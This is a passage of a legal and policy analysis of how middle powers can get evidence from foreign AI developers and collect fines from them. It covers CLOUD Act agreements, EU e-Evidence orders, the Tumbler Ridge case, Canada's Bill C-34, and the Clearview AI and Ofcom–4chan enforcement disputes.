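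The Convention is better suited to disputes like the one between ANI and OpenAI in Delhi, where a judge could ask for American help getting documents about model training. The receiving state can still refuse a request it thinks would harm its sovereignty or security, and many members restrict requests for documents before trial. If a developer appeals a regulator's fine, the appeal court might be able to use the Convention, but the regulator will already have had to decide the case without the evidence.

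Section 1782 of the US judicial code offers regulators more, because it allows a federal court to order a person in its district to give testimony or documents for a proceeding before a foreign tribunal. In *Intel v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that the European Commission could count as a tribunal when it decided competition cases, and that a formal proceeding need not have begun if it was within reasonable contemplation. An AI regulator with similar powers to decide cases could also apply. However, American judges may refuse an application that meets every condition. In the Intel case, the Commission had said that it did not want the documents, and the trial court later refused to order them. A judge might also hesitate to release trade secrets about a frontier model, and section 1782 cannot provide continuing access to the model.

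### Making a failure to report a crime

A middle power could try to avoid these problems by making it a crime to conceal a serious AI incident or fail to report one. Police could then open a criminal case against a developer that stayed silent and send a request through the central authority. The requester would then qualify, since a police force is plainly a foreign authority under section 3512.

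Dual criminality would still be a problem. The United States has no general federal crime of failing to report an AI incident, and California's SB 53 punishes a missed report with a civil penalty. An American judge could not issue a search warrant, because that requires an offense punishable by more than a year in prison. This requirement applies only to search warrants, so if the treaty did not require dual criminality for lesser measures, a prosecutor might still get a subpoena for business records, such as emails in which staff discussed whether to notify the foreign government.

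An offence of deliberate concealment would be more likely to match an American crime than an offence of missing a deadline. In 2022 an American jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal inquiry and concealing a felony. He had hidden a 2016 data breach from regulators who were already investigating the company's security, and the hackers had signed agreements to keep quiet. A foreign law against similar behaviour would cover conduct that American courts treat as criminal. The match would be weaker for an accident like the Medicare breach, because the American crime of concealing a felony requires an underlying felony, and an agent's unintended break-in may not be one.

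The new offence would also do little to reveal incidents, because police cannot suspect a developer of hiding one until they have learned of it from somebody else. The threat of prosecution might persuade executives who travel to the country to report sooner, but that pressure would come from the country's own power to arrest them.

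## CLOUD Act agreements and orders sent directly to providers

British and Australian investigators can get a suspect's records from an American company without going through an American prosecutor or judge. Their governments have agreements with the United States under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, that let them send orders directly to the company. Most other middle powers still depend on treaty requests, although courts in some of them also order foreign companies to hand over data.

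### The two halves of the CLOUD Act

One half of the Act covers American investigators' access to data stored abroad. In 2013 they obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin, and the company argued that an American warrant did not apply to data in Ireland. Before the Supreme Court could decide the case, Congress passed the Act, which requires a US provider to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. If OpenAI kept Canadian users' conversations on a server in Montreal, an American court could still order the company to produce them.

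Even US allies dislike American courts' power to reach data held by US-based providers. Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026) cites Microsoft's June 2025 testimony to the French Senate as proof that these providers cannot guarantee to keep Canadian data out of the courts' reach. The Canadian government raised a similar concern in a November 2025 white paper, according to Chatham House.

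The other half of the CLOUD Act is more useful to middle powers. The Stored Communications Act normally bars American providers from giving the contents of users' messages to a foreign government, even one with a valid order from its own courts. The CLOUD Act lets the US government lift this ban for a country by signing an agreement with it.

The agreement does not oblige a company to obey a partner country's order. The Department of Justice says the order's legal effect "comes only from the foreign country's law". If a company in California ignores a British order, the British government has to enforce it under British law, against whatever the company has in Britain.

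To qualify for an agreement, a country must persuade the US attorney general that its laws protect privacy and civil liberties. Congress then has 180 days to block the agreement, which lapses after five years unless both sides renew it. A partner's orders must also stay within several limits:

- The order must concern a serious crime. The British agreement defines this as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison.
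- It must name a specific person, account, device or other identifier, which rules out bulk collection, as Covington's *U.S. and U.K. Sign CLOUD Act Agreement* (2019) explains.
- It must not target anyone in the United States, or American citizens and permanent residents anywhere.
- A judge or other independent authority must be able to review it.
- The partner must not use it to infringe freedom of speech.

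The Act's definition of a US person also includes companies incorporated in the United States. A British order can therefore seek data from a London fraudster's OpenAI account, but it cannot target OpenAI itself. A safety regulator cannot use the agreement without a criminal case.

### Two agreements and two unfinished negotiations

The British agreement took effect on 3 October 2022 and the Australian one on 31 January 2024, according to BSA (2025), a software industry group. The best figures on their use come from a report that the US Justice Department sent to Congress in late 2024, which *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (Salgado, 2025) breaks down. By October 2024, British authorities had sent 20,142 orders to US providers, while American authorities had sent 63 requests to British ones.

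Most of the 20,142 British orders were for wiretaps, and only 37 were overseas production orders, which seek stored data. A request for a suspect's saved prompts would be closer to a production order than to a wiretap. Treaties do not cover wiretaps, so the agreement barely reduced the workload of the American office that handles treaty requests. Britain kept sending it requests at the same rate as before.

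British officials credited the agreement with 368 arrests in the first half of 2024 and the seizure of 94 firearms and 3.5 tons of drugs. The report does not show what share of the orders produced anything useful. Salgado, who ran Google's law enforcement and security team for 13 years, nevertheless thinks the agreements are worth keeping. The Balsillie paper treats the same total as evidence of routine secret surveillance.

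Canada has been negotiating a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States since 2022. In *Chasing Surveillance Powers, Canada Risks the CLOUD Act Deal It Needs* (2026), Salgado reports that Canada's treaty requests to the United States take roughly three to six months. He says the Canadian government is putting a deal at risk with Bill C-22, which would let ministers secretly order foreign providers to build surveillance capabilities into their services. Members of Congress warned Canada in May 2026 that the bill could prevent an agreement. The House of Commons has since added limits on orders that would create a "systemic vulnerability" or require decryption, but Salgado considers them too weak.

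Some Canadians oppose any agreement. Khoo and Robertson (2025), in *Canada-U.S. Cross-Border Surveillance Negotiations Raise Constitutional and Human Rights Whirlwind*, warn that under an agreement American police could demand personal data directly from providers in Canada. Robertson expects Bill C-22 to bring a deal closer, according to Citizen Lab's *Trump Wants to Tap Your Phone. Ottawa Might Let Him* (2026). Salgado predicts the opposite. They disagree partly about whether Washington cares more about easier access to Canadian data or the security of American products.

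The EU opened talks with the United States on a CLOUD Act agreement in 2019 and revived them in 2023. It still had no agreement by June 2025, when *Witness Statement of Richard Salgado and Exhibits* (Salgado, 2025) listed only the agreements with Britain and Australia.

### The British order to Apple

The risk to Canada's talks comes largely from a British dispute. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the government to issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to give the authorities access to data. In early 2025 the press reported that Apple had received one targeting Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys for a user's iCloud files on the user's devices. Apple does not hold the keys, so it cannot read the files even if a court orders it to.

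Apple withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, called the reported demand an "egregious" violation of Americans' rights. Two Democratic members of Congress asked the attorney general to reconsider whether Britain qualified for its CLOUD Act agreement (Stars and Stripes, 2025). The Justice Department had renewed that agreement three months earlier.

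In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but the *Financial Times* reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order. The court record from Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) includes both accounts and quotes two members of Congress who wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the attorney general and the vice president but not discuss the matter further with Congress.

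The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim after circumstances changed, and the company brought another in July 2026. On 19 November the judges confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, something ministers had refused to admit for almost two years. The judges have not decided whether the notice is lawful. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reports that a hearing on that question should take place in the first half of 2027. The government says the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police.

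Britain got an American company to change a product, but only for people in Britain, and the change left them with weaker protection. If an AI regulator orders a developer to alter a model, the developer may likewise withdraw the affected feature in that country and leave it unchanged everywhere else.

Salgado wants future CLOUD Act agreements to prohibit partners from imposing technical capability orders, minimum data retention periods and localisation rules on US providers. An AI safety regulator might want to impose all three, for example to make a developer keep logs for investigators. If the US adopted his proposal, a middle power might have to choose between those rules and faster access to evidence.

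### Whether an AI developer is covered

The CLOUD Act applies to providers of an "electronic communication service" or a "remote computing service". The Stored Communications Act defines a remote computing service as one that offers computer storage or processing to the public over a network. The British agreement similarly covers companies that let the public communicate, store computer data or process it. A chatbot that takes a user's text, processes it on a remote server and saves the conversation fits this wording fairly well.

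The British agreement covers the content of communications, data that a provider stores or processes for a user, and the related metadata and subscriber details. The table applies those categories to the records that an AI investigation might need. Its classifications are an interpretation of the agreement's text, not settled law.

| Record | Could a British order reach it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
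| A suspect's prompts and the model's answers | Probably | The developer processes and stores them for the user |
| Logs of the tools that the model used in the suspect's session | Probably, if the developer links them to the account | They are metadata about processing for a user |
| The developer's safety evaluations | No | The developer made them for itself |
| The weights of the developer's own model | No | They are the company's property and not a user's data |
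| A modified open-weight model that a suspect keeps with a US cloud company | Probably | The cloud company stores it for the suspect |
| Logs of an internal test | Almost certainly not | The test had no outside user, and the developer is a US person |

An order could therefore help police reconstruct how a criminal used a model, but not help an auditor find out why the model complied with the requests. Australia has an agreement, but an order would not have helped it with the Medicare breach, because the records were from OpenAI's own test. The agreements also cover only handing over or intercepting data, so a partner cannot use them to order a shutdown.

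### Direct orders in Europe

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation of 2023, which applies from 18 August 2026, lets a judge or prosecutor in one member state send a production order directly to a provider's representative in another. The provider has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation covers any provider that offers its services in the EU, wherever it stores the data, and an accompanying directive requires foreign providers to name a representative in the EU. A provider that disobeys an order can be fined up to 2 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

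The regulation covers services that let users communicate with each other, and services that store or process data for users if storage is a defining part of the service. A chatbot with a searchable history of past conversations may qualify, while a developer that processes a company's requests and keeps nothing has a stronger argument that it does not. As with the CLOUD Act, the orders are for obtaining data about particular users in criminal cases, so the European AI Office cannot use them to inspect a model.

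An American developer could still face conflicting duties. A French judge might order it to produce a suspect's prompts, which the Stored Communications Act forbids. If the developer objects, a court in the country that issued the order decides whether to uphold it. An agreement between the EU and the United States would remove the conflict by lifting the American ban. For a Chinese service, the conflict would be with China's Data Security Law, and the EU has no prospect of a similar agreement with China.

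The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which opened for signature in 2022, has wider membership but a narrower purpose. It lets police in one member country request subscriber information, such as the name behind an account, directly from a provider in another. If the provider does not answer within 30 days, the police have to turn to the provider's government. The procedure does not cover prompts or answers, and a country may opt out of it when ratifying the protocol. The Seoul police might identify a suspect this way, but they would need another channel to learn what he asked the model to do.

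### Courts that do not wait for an agreement

Some courts have ordered foreign companies to produce data without any agreement. In 2007 a Belgian prosecutor asked Yahoo to identify the people behind email accounts used for fraud. Yahoo had no office in Belgium and told the prosecutor to use the treaty process. Belgium's highest court upheld Yahoo's conviction for not complying in 2015. It reasoned that Yahoo took an active part in Belgian economic life, partly through advertising aimed at local users, and that the order did not require Belgian officials to act abroad.

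The Belgian courts went further with Skype, an internet calling service based in Luxembourg. An investigating judge had ordered the company to help intercept a suspect's calls, and Skype replied that its system made this technically impossible. The courts held that Skype had created the difficulty itself by how it designed the service, and in 2019 the highest court upheld a fine of €30,000. On this reasoning, a court could punish an AI developer for failing to build a means of complying with the law, although the fine would have to be far larger to deter the developer.

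Canada has tried the same approach through a local affiliate. In 2024 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) obtained a production order against OVHcloud, a French company with a Canadian subsidiary, for account data linked to servers in France, Britain and Australia. French law forbids companies from giving such data to foreign authorities outside the treaty process, and violators face up to six months in prison. An Ontario judge nevertheless refused to revoke the order in September 2025, and OVHcloud challenged the decision in a higher court.

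An order served on an affiliate can leave the parent company to decide which country's law to break. In Ontario, the police asked for a narrow set of account records, which a French engineer could easily have copied. A frontier model's developer and its home state would resist an order for the model's weights much more strongly.

### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier because of its content, but had not told the police. The case raises separate questions about what the company was allowed to disclose, what the police could have demanded, and whether anyone had to report the danger.

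OpenAI had considerable freedom to disclose user information. The Stored Communications Act permits a provider to give a user's messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The exception covers disclosure to American agencies, so a cautious company might send the messages to the FBI to pass on to Canada. It could give account details, such as a name, directly to the Canadian police.

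In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that the company had not referred the shooter's account to the police because it did not meet the company's own threshold. An automated system had flagged the account in June 2025, but human reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria, because a user might not mention the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the account under the new rules. OpenAI found the shooter's second account only after her name became public.

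The police could have demanded very little before the attack. A Canadian judge needs reasonable grounds to believe that somebody has committed or will commit an offence before making a production order, and OpenAI had not told the police about the chats that might have provided those grounds. A CLOUD Act agreement would not have changed this, but it would have helped after the shooting, when investigators knew whose account they wanted. Without one, they could send a treaty request or seek a production order in British Columbia. The province's highest court held in 2018, in a case about the advertising site Craigslist, that a judge could make such an order against a company with only a virtual presence there. In the end, OpenAI shared the second account with the police when it found it.

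OpenAI also seems to have had no legal duty to report. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic in Ottawa, argues that Parliament had set no clear rules on what AI companies must do when they detect dangerous behaviour. The day after the shooting, OpenAI officials met a British Columbia government representative to discuss opening the company's first Canadian office. The officials did not mention that they might have evidence, according to the provincial government's statement in Global News' *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. The following day, they asked for a contact at the RCMP.

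### Canada's response

The federal government began by asking for voluntary changes. In the February letter, OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and further work on its criteria for referrals. Sam Altman, its chief executive, met the AI minister, Evan Solomon, in March and agreed to report on the company's new systems for spotting dangerous users. Solomon also said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine OpenAI's model, as CKOM reported.

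Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that by April the country's AI safety institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" (meadowlakeNOW, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026). This was more than a Canadian court order had obtained, but a company's procedures are only part of what an auditor would examine. The access also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Solomon said the company would apply its new criteria to old cases and report any that qualified, but OpenAI did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

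Canada had no general AI law. An earlier bill died in January 2025, and the government has since preferred laws against specific harms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*. In June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would also regulate large chatbot services. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available at that moment.

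The bill would not require OpenAI to call the police. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) notes that the bill relies on transparency rather than a duty to report incidents. Operators would publish safety plans with risk assessments and statistics. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* points out that a new Digital Safety Commission could issue guidance on when to contact the police. Under the bill as introduced, OpenAI could lawfully have interrupted the shooter's chats and banned her account without telling the RCMP.

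CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* favours voluntary standards over a strict reporting duty, because such a duty would change the role of AI companies. Companies would develop the standards with police and health professionals. A company facing penalties for failing to report might also send the police large numbers of harmless conversations. But voluntary standards let each company set its own threshold for reporting, and OpenAI has admitted that its old threshold was too high for this case.

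Bill C-34 would give the Commission much broader inspection powers than a CLOUD Act agreement would provide. They would not depend on a criminal case or a named account, although inspectors could act only in Canada. The Commission could summon witnesses and demand documents, and its inspectors could enter premises with a warrant, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026). Its compliance orders could be enforced as Federal Court orders, and the maximum fine would be the greater of C$20 million and 5 percent of global revenue.

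Pressure for tougher rules grew in September 2026, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge shooter. British Columbia's attorney general asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to hold AI to account, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new law.

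On 5 December the bill was still in committee, with amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. Later regulations would set much of the detail, including how many users a chatbot must have before the rules apply. DLA Piper expects it could take years for all the provisions to come into force.

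## Fines and judgments that must be collected abroad

If an American chatbot company refused to pay a fine under Canada's Bill C-34, the government could seize whatever the company owned in Canada. To collect the rest, the government would have to ask an American court to enforce the fine, and American courts do not normally collect other countries' fines.

### Why fines stop at the border

Courts in most countries refuse to enforce foreign taxes and criminal penalties, and many refuse foreign regulatory claims too. Chief Justice John Marshall stated the American rule in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". The usual justification is that collecting another state's fine would let that state exercise sovereign power abroad. In 1955 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected the Indian government's claim for tax from a British company in liquidation.

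A regulator cannot avoid the rule against enforcing foreign penalties by calling its fine something else. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court asked whether the purpose of a foreign law is to punish an offence against the public or to compensate an injured person. Under that test, a fine for failing to report an AI incident is a penalty, but damages awarded to a hospital hacked by an AI agent are compensation.

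OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, whose statute on foreign money judgments excludes taxes, fines and other penalties. A judge could still enforce a fine as a courtesy to the foreign government, but the statute does not require it.

The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 does not help regulators collect fines abroad either. It requires its members to enforce many of each other's court judgments in civil or commercial matters, but it expressly excludes revenue, customs and administrative matters. It applies between the EU and the UK. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and even ratification would not help the European Commission collect a fine under the AI Act.

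Governments can make exceptions by treaty. Under the US tax treaties with Canada and a few other countries, each side helps collect the other's taxes, but no equivalent exists for AI fines.

### Why damages awards have a better chance

A private claimant who wins compensation abroad can use the California statute. If the news publishers suing OpenAI in Ontario won damages there, they could ask a California court to enforce the award. OpenAI could object that the Ontario court lacked jurisdiction over it or that the judgment violated public policy, but not that the award was a fine.

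Even a court-ordered penalty can qualify for enforcement abroad if the money goes to a private person. A French court ordered a San Francisco art publisher to pay about €2 million to the owner of the rights in photographs of Picasso's works, because the publisher had repeatedly defied an order to stop reproducing the photographs. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the award was not a fine or penalty under California law, and in 2022 it rejected an argument that the award violated American free-speech policy.

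A middle power could therefore write a right to compensation into its AI law alongside the regulator's fines. Its government could also sue as a victim, for example to recover the cost of repairing a hacked portal. A US court would be more likely to treat such a suit as an ordinary civil claim than as an attempt to collect a penalty.

The Hague Convention would be less useful for such claims, even if the United States ratified it. It excludes privacy cases, and for injury or property damage, one of its main grounds for enforcement requires that the harmful act took place in the country whose court issued the judgment. If a model running in Oregon damaged equipment in Seoul, the developer could argue that the act took place in Oregon.

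Damages also cannot replace an audit or a shutdown. California's statute covers only money judgments, so it would not apply to a Korean order to open a model to inspectors.

### Clearview AI

Regulators have fined Clearview AI even though it has almost nothing in their countries. The company copies photographs of faces from the public internet into a database and sells searches of it, mainly to the police. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that Clearview has no presence in the UK and no British police clients, but its database includes people in the UK.

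| Country | Sanction | Ruling on jurisdiction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £7.5 million fine and an enforcement notice, 2022 | A tribunal found no jurisdiction in 2023; a higher one reversed this in 2025 | Fine still in dispute |
| France | €20 million fine, 2022, and a €5.2 million penalty for non-compliance, 2023 | The regulator claimed jurisdiction under EU privacy law | No reported payment |
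| Italy | €20 million fine and a deletion order, 2022 | As in France | No reported payment |
| Greece | €20 million fine and a deletion order, 2022 | As in France | No reported payment |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million fine, 2024, with up to €5.1 million more for non-compliance | As in France | Clearview called the decision unenforceable |
| Australia | Order to stop collecting and delete images, 2021; no fine | A tribunal agreed in 2023 that Clearview carried on business there | The regulator ended its pursuit in 2024 |
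| Canada | Orders from British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec, 2021; no fines | Courts in British Columbia (2024) and Alberta (2025) accepted jurisdiction | Clearview had already left the market in 2020 |

The fines and penalties from the four EU countries total about €96 million, not counting any further Dutch penalties. In *60 miliard tváří*, an article for the Czech news site Lupa.cz, Vlačihová treats the case as a test of Europe's tools for enforcing privacy rights and says the test is going badly.

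Clearview has mostly lost on jurisdiction. The first British tribunal ruled that UK privacy law did not cover its work because its customers were foreign police and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on 6 October 2025 in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). But the Upper Tribunal sent the case back without deciding whether the fine should stand, as RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) points out.

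Clearview then got permission to take the question of jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal, according to *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), published by the ICO, the British privacy regulator that imposed the fine. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the hearing was set for 19–21 October 2026. More than four years after imposing the fine, the ICO is still litigating over whether Clearview owes it. If the ICO wins, it will still have to find assets to seize.

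The Canadian courts used the same "real and substantial connection" test that Ontario's court applied to OpenAI. The Alberta judge accepted the regulator's jurisdiction but struck down part of the province's privacy rules because it restricted free expression too broadly. A developer could make a similar argument against an AI safety rule that limits what a model may output.

The sanctions probably affected Clearview's sales more than its database. The company stopped serving Canadian customers while regulators were investigating, and Canadian police forces could no longer use its service, but it did not have to destroy its database to leave the market. Clearview is fighting hardest against deletion. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's argument that a deletion order could end its business.

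In the United States, where courts can reach it directly, Clearview has made bigger concessions. To settle an Illinois case in 2022, it accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving most private companies access to its database. Even in the United States, claimants have struggled to get cash. A separate nationwide settlement offered members of the public a company stake then worth about $50 million instead of an immediate payment. A federal appeals court threw out that settlement in July 2026 (Bilyk, 2026, *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*). The judges called its benefits "meager" (Law360, *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*).

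Some European officials and campaigners have started to pursue the people who run Clearview. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it was examining whether it could hold the directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. A conviction could make travel to Europe risky for the managers, but it would not by itself remove anyone's face from the database.

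### Ofcom's fines on 4chan

4chan, an American message board, has defied the UK's Online Safety Act more openly. It has more than 20 million monthly visitors, about 1.4 million of them British, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom Your Case Is Legally Void and Will Make Excellent Hamster*. In 2025 Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, asked 4chan for its worldwide revenue and its assessment of the risk from illegal content.

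The first of these resembles what an AI regulator would want at the start of an audit. 4chan provided neither, so Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025, plus daily penalties that reached £6,000. Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026) lists another £520,000 in fines, including £50,000 for failing to carry out the risk assessment. When Ofcom renewed its demand for the £520,000, 4chan's lawyer replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

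The forums 4chan and Kiwi Farms sued Ofcom in Washington, D.C., to stop it from applying the UK's Online Safety Act to them. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026 because American law generally protects foreign government bodies from lawsuits. The judge rejected the forums' argument that an exception for commercial activity applied, finding that Ofcom was acting as a regulator.

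The judge did not decide whether Ofcom's fines were enforceable in the United States, but Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes him as saying that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution and need not enforce foreign penal judgments at all. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, so his reading of the remarks as a victory is partisan. A month later Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it could not recover the money.

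Other companies have also left their fines unpaid. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom's online safety director to a House of Lords committee, reports 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and together they paid £135,000, less than 2 percent of the total. Griffiths says Ofcom's early cases mainly involved small, risky services based overseas, some of which had deliberately organised themselves to avoid enforcement. He expects larger firms to be more likely to pay.

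A company may change its behaviour without paying its fine. Of the nine providers that had not paid, four had blocked British visitors and three had changed nothing, according to a report in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). One pornography provider introduced age checks as Ofcom fined it £730,000, in a case announced in September (Ofcom, 2026). Byrne says that Ofcom sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. If he is right, most of the others did not openly defy Ofcom, though they may not have complied fully.

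### American laws against foreign censorship

The SPEECH Act of 2010 already bars US courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American free-speech standards. It passed Congress unanimously, according to R Street Institute's *What Congress Can Learn From the GRANITE Act*.

A bill called the GRANITE Act would go much further. R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026) says it would bar all US state and federal courts from enforcing a foreign judgment, fine or order based on a foreign censorship law. In October 2026 the bill was before both houses of Congress, and a related bill, the HOMEFRONT Act, was before the House. Byrne says either bill would remove foreign regulators' immunity so that Americans could sue them. Alexandersson's *GRANITE ACT* (2026), written for a Swedish digital rights group, says such a suit could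 establish that a demand is unenforceable but could not win damages. Inserra's *The GRANITE Act* (2026) supports the bill for this "targeted relief".

Wyoming considered its own version earlier in the year. Its House passed the bill 46 to 12, but LegiList's *Wyoming GRANITE Act* (2026) records that it failed on 3 March. That bill would have let people sue foreign states. A working draft for 2027, the Wyoming Legislature's *Protected expression-limits on foreign judgments* (2026), would instead allow suits against Wyoming itself if the state helps enforce a forbidden judgment.

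These bills would change little for ordinary AI fines, which American courts already tend to refuse to enforce. They could matter more for private damages, which claimants now have a reasonable chance of collecting. Much would depend on how the bills define censorship. Tech Policy Press' *Wyoming's GRANITE Act Hints at Global Speech Battle to Come* reports that the Wyoming bill covered foreign laws with a "substantial effect" of restricting expression, but only if those laws would be unenforceable under the US or Wyoming constitution. An order to stop a chatbot from answering certain questions might qualify. A duty to report that an AI agent had hacked a hospital is much harder to describe as censorship, though a developer could argue that the government was forcing it to speak.

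Alexandersson points out that most large social media companies have European subsidiaries, often in Ireland, and that the federal bill would not protect those subsidiaries or their assets. The same would apply to an AI developer with a European subsidiary.

### When the company has something to lose

In December 2024 Italy's privacy authority fined OpenAI €15 million over its handling of personal data for ChatGPT. OpenAI said this was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the relevant period. Unlike Clearview, it had an Irish subsidiary and a growing European business, and it challenged the fine in court. A court in Rome suspended the fine in 2025 and annulled it in March 2026.

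The same authority fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025. It found that Luka had no valid legal basis for using people's data and no effective age checks. It is less clear whether Luka appealed or paid the fine.

A local presence makes a developer more likely to come to court, but it doesn't guarantee that the regulator will win. Meta is contesting in a UK court how Ofcom uses worldwide revenue to calculate fines, according to Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*. Meta, X and TikTok also went to court over Ofcom's demands for data on content moderation and lost, as Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports. An AI regulator would much rather face companies that challenge its demands in court than one that ignores them, as 4chan ignored a demand for information.

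Griffiths says collection is relatively straightforward when a company has assets in the UK. Ofcom gets a court judgment for the debt, and bailiffs seize property to cover it. A court may also be able to order a local business that owes the developer money to pay the regulator instead. This makes it easier to collect from a developer with a few large corporate contracts than from one with thousands of small subscriptions billed from abroad.

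A regulator has to fine a company whose assets it can take. If it fines a Californian parent company, the local sales subsidiary may argue that it is a separate company and does not owe the money. Brazil's Supreme Court overrode this kind of objection in 2024. The social network X had closed its Brazilian office and left fines unpaid, so the court took about 18 million reais (over $3 million) from the local accounts of X and Starlink, a satellite internet company. It treated both as part of Elon Musk's economic group, although they had different shareholders. The court could collect because Starlink had paying customers and money in Brazil, but such seizures might discourage other foreign companies from keeping money there.

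Collecting from a Chinese developer with no local business would be at least as hard as collecting from an American one. Chinese courts enforce foreign civil judgments only on the basis of a treaty or reciprocity, and they may refuse on much the same grounds that China may use to reject a request for evidence. A company that gives away its model's weights may earn nothing in the regulating state, even if thousands of people there run the model.

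### The arithmetic of deterrence

Companies weigh the cost of obeying a rule against what they expect to lose by breaking it. The expected fine is the size of the fine multiplied by the probability that the regulator discovers and proves the breach, and by the probability that it then collects the money.

The table assumes a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, roughly the annual rate that *The Wall Street Journal* reported for OpenAI in late November 2026. It also assumes that the regulator has proved the breach and imposed the maximum fine. Under the EU AI Act, the maximum for the developer of a general-purpose model is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. South Korea's maximum is 30 million won. The low collection rate of 2 percent is close to what Ofcom has achieved so far, and the 90 percent rate is an assumption for a developer with substantial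 local assets.

| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1.5 billion | About $20,000 |
| Time the developer needs to earn that amount | 11 days | 13 seconds |
| Expected payment at 2 percent collection | $30 million | $400 |
| Expected payment at 90 percent collection | $1.35 billion | $18,000 |

Better collection barely matters in Korea because the maximum fine is so low. In Europe, it makes the difference between about five hours of revenue and almost ten days. The EU figure is somewhat high for a fast-growing developer, because the Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year. If the developer earned only $15 billion that year, the maximum would be $450 million. For developers with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is more than 3 percent of their turnover, so a small laboratory can still face a large fine.

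Suppose an audit would delay a new model and cost the developer $300 million in lost sales. A $1.5 billion fine would outweigh that loss only if the developer expected more than a 20 percent chance of having to pay it. A regulator can easily prove that an audit never took place, so that chance depends mostly on whether the regulator can collect the fine. The developer would save money by refusing the audit if fines were collected at Ofcom's rate, but it would be far better off cooperating if the rate were 90 percent.

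Hiding incidents is harder to deter because the regulator may never learn of them. If it discovered one in five, the expected fine for hiding one would be $270 million for a developer with good local assets and $6 million for one without them. Larger fines alone would do little if the developer thought nobody would find out, though it might still report an incident to protect its reputation or its relationship with the government.

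Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and companies can delay payment through years of appeals, so fines probably deter less than these figures suggest. But an unpaid fine can make it harder for a company to open an office or sign large contracts in the country later, which gives a growing developer a reason to settle.

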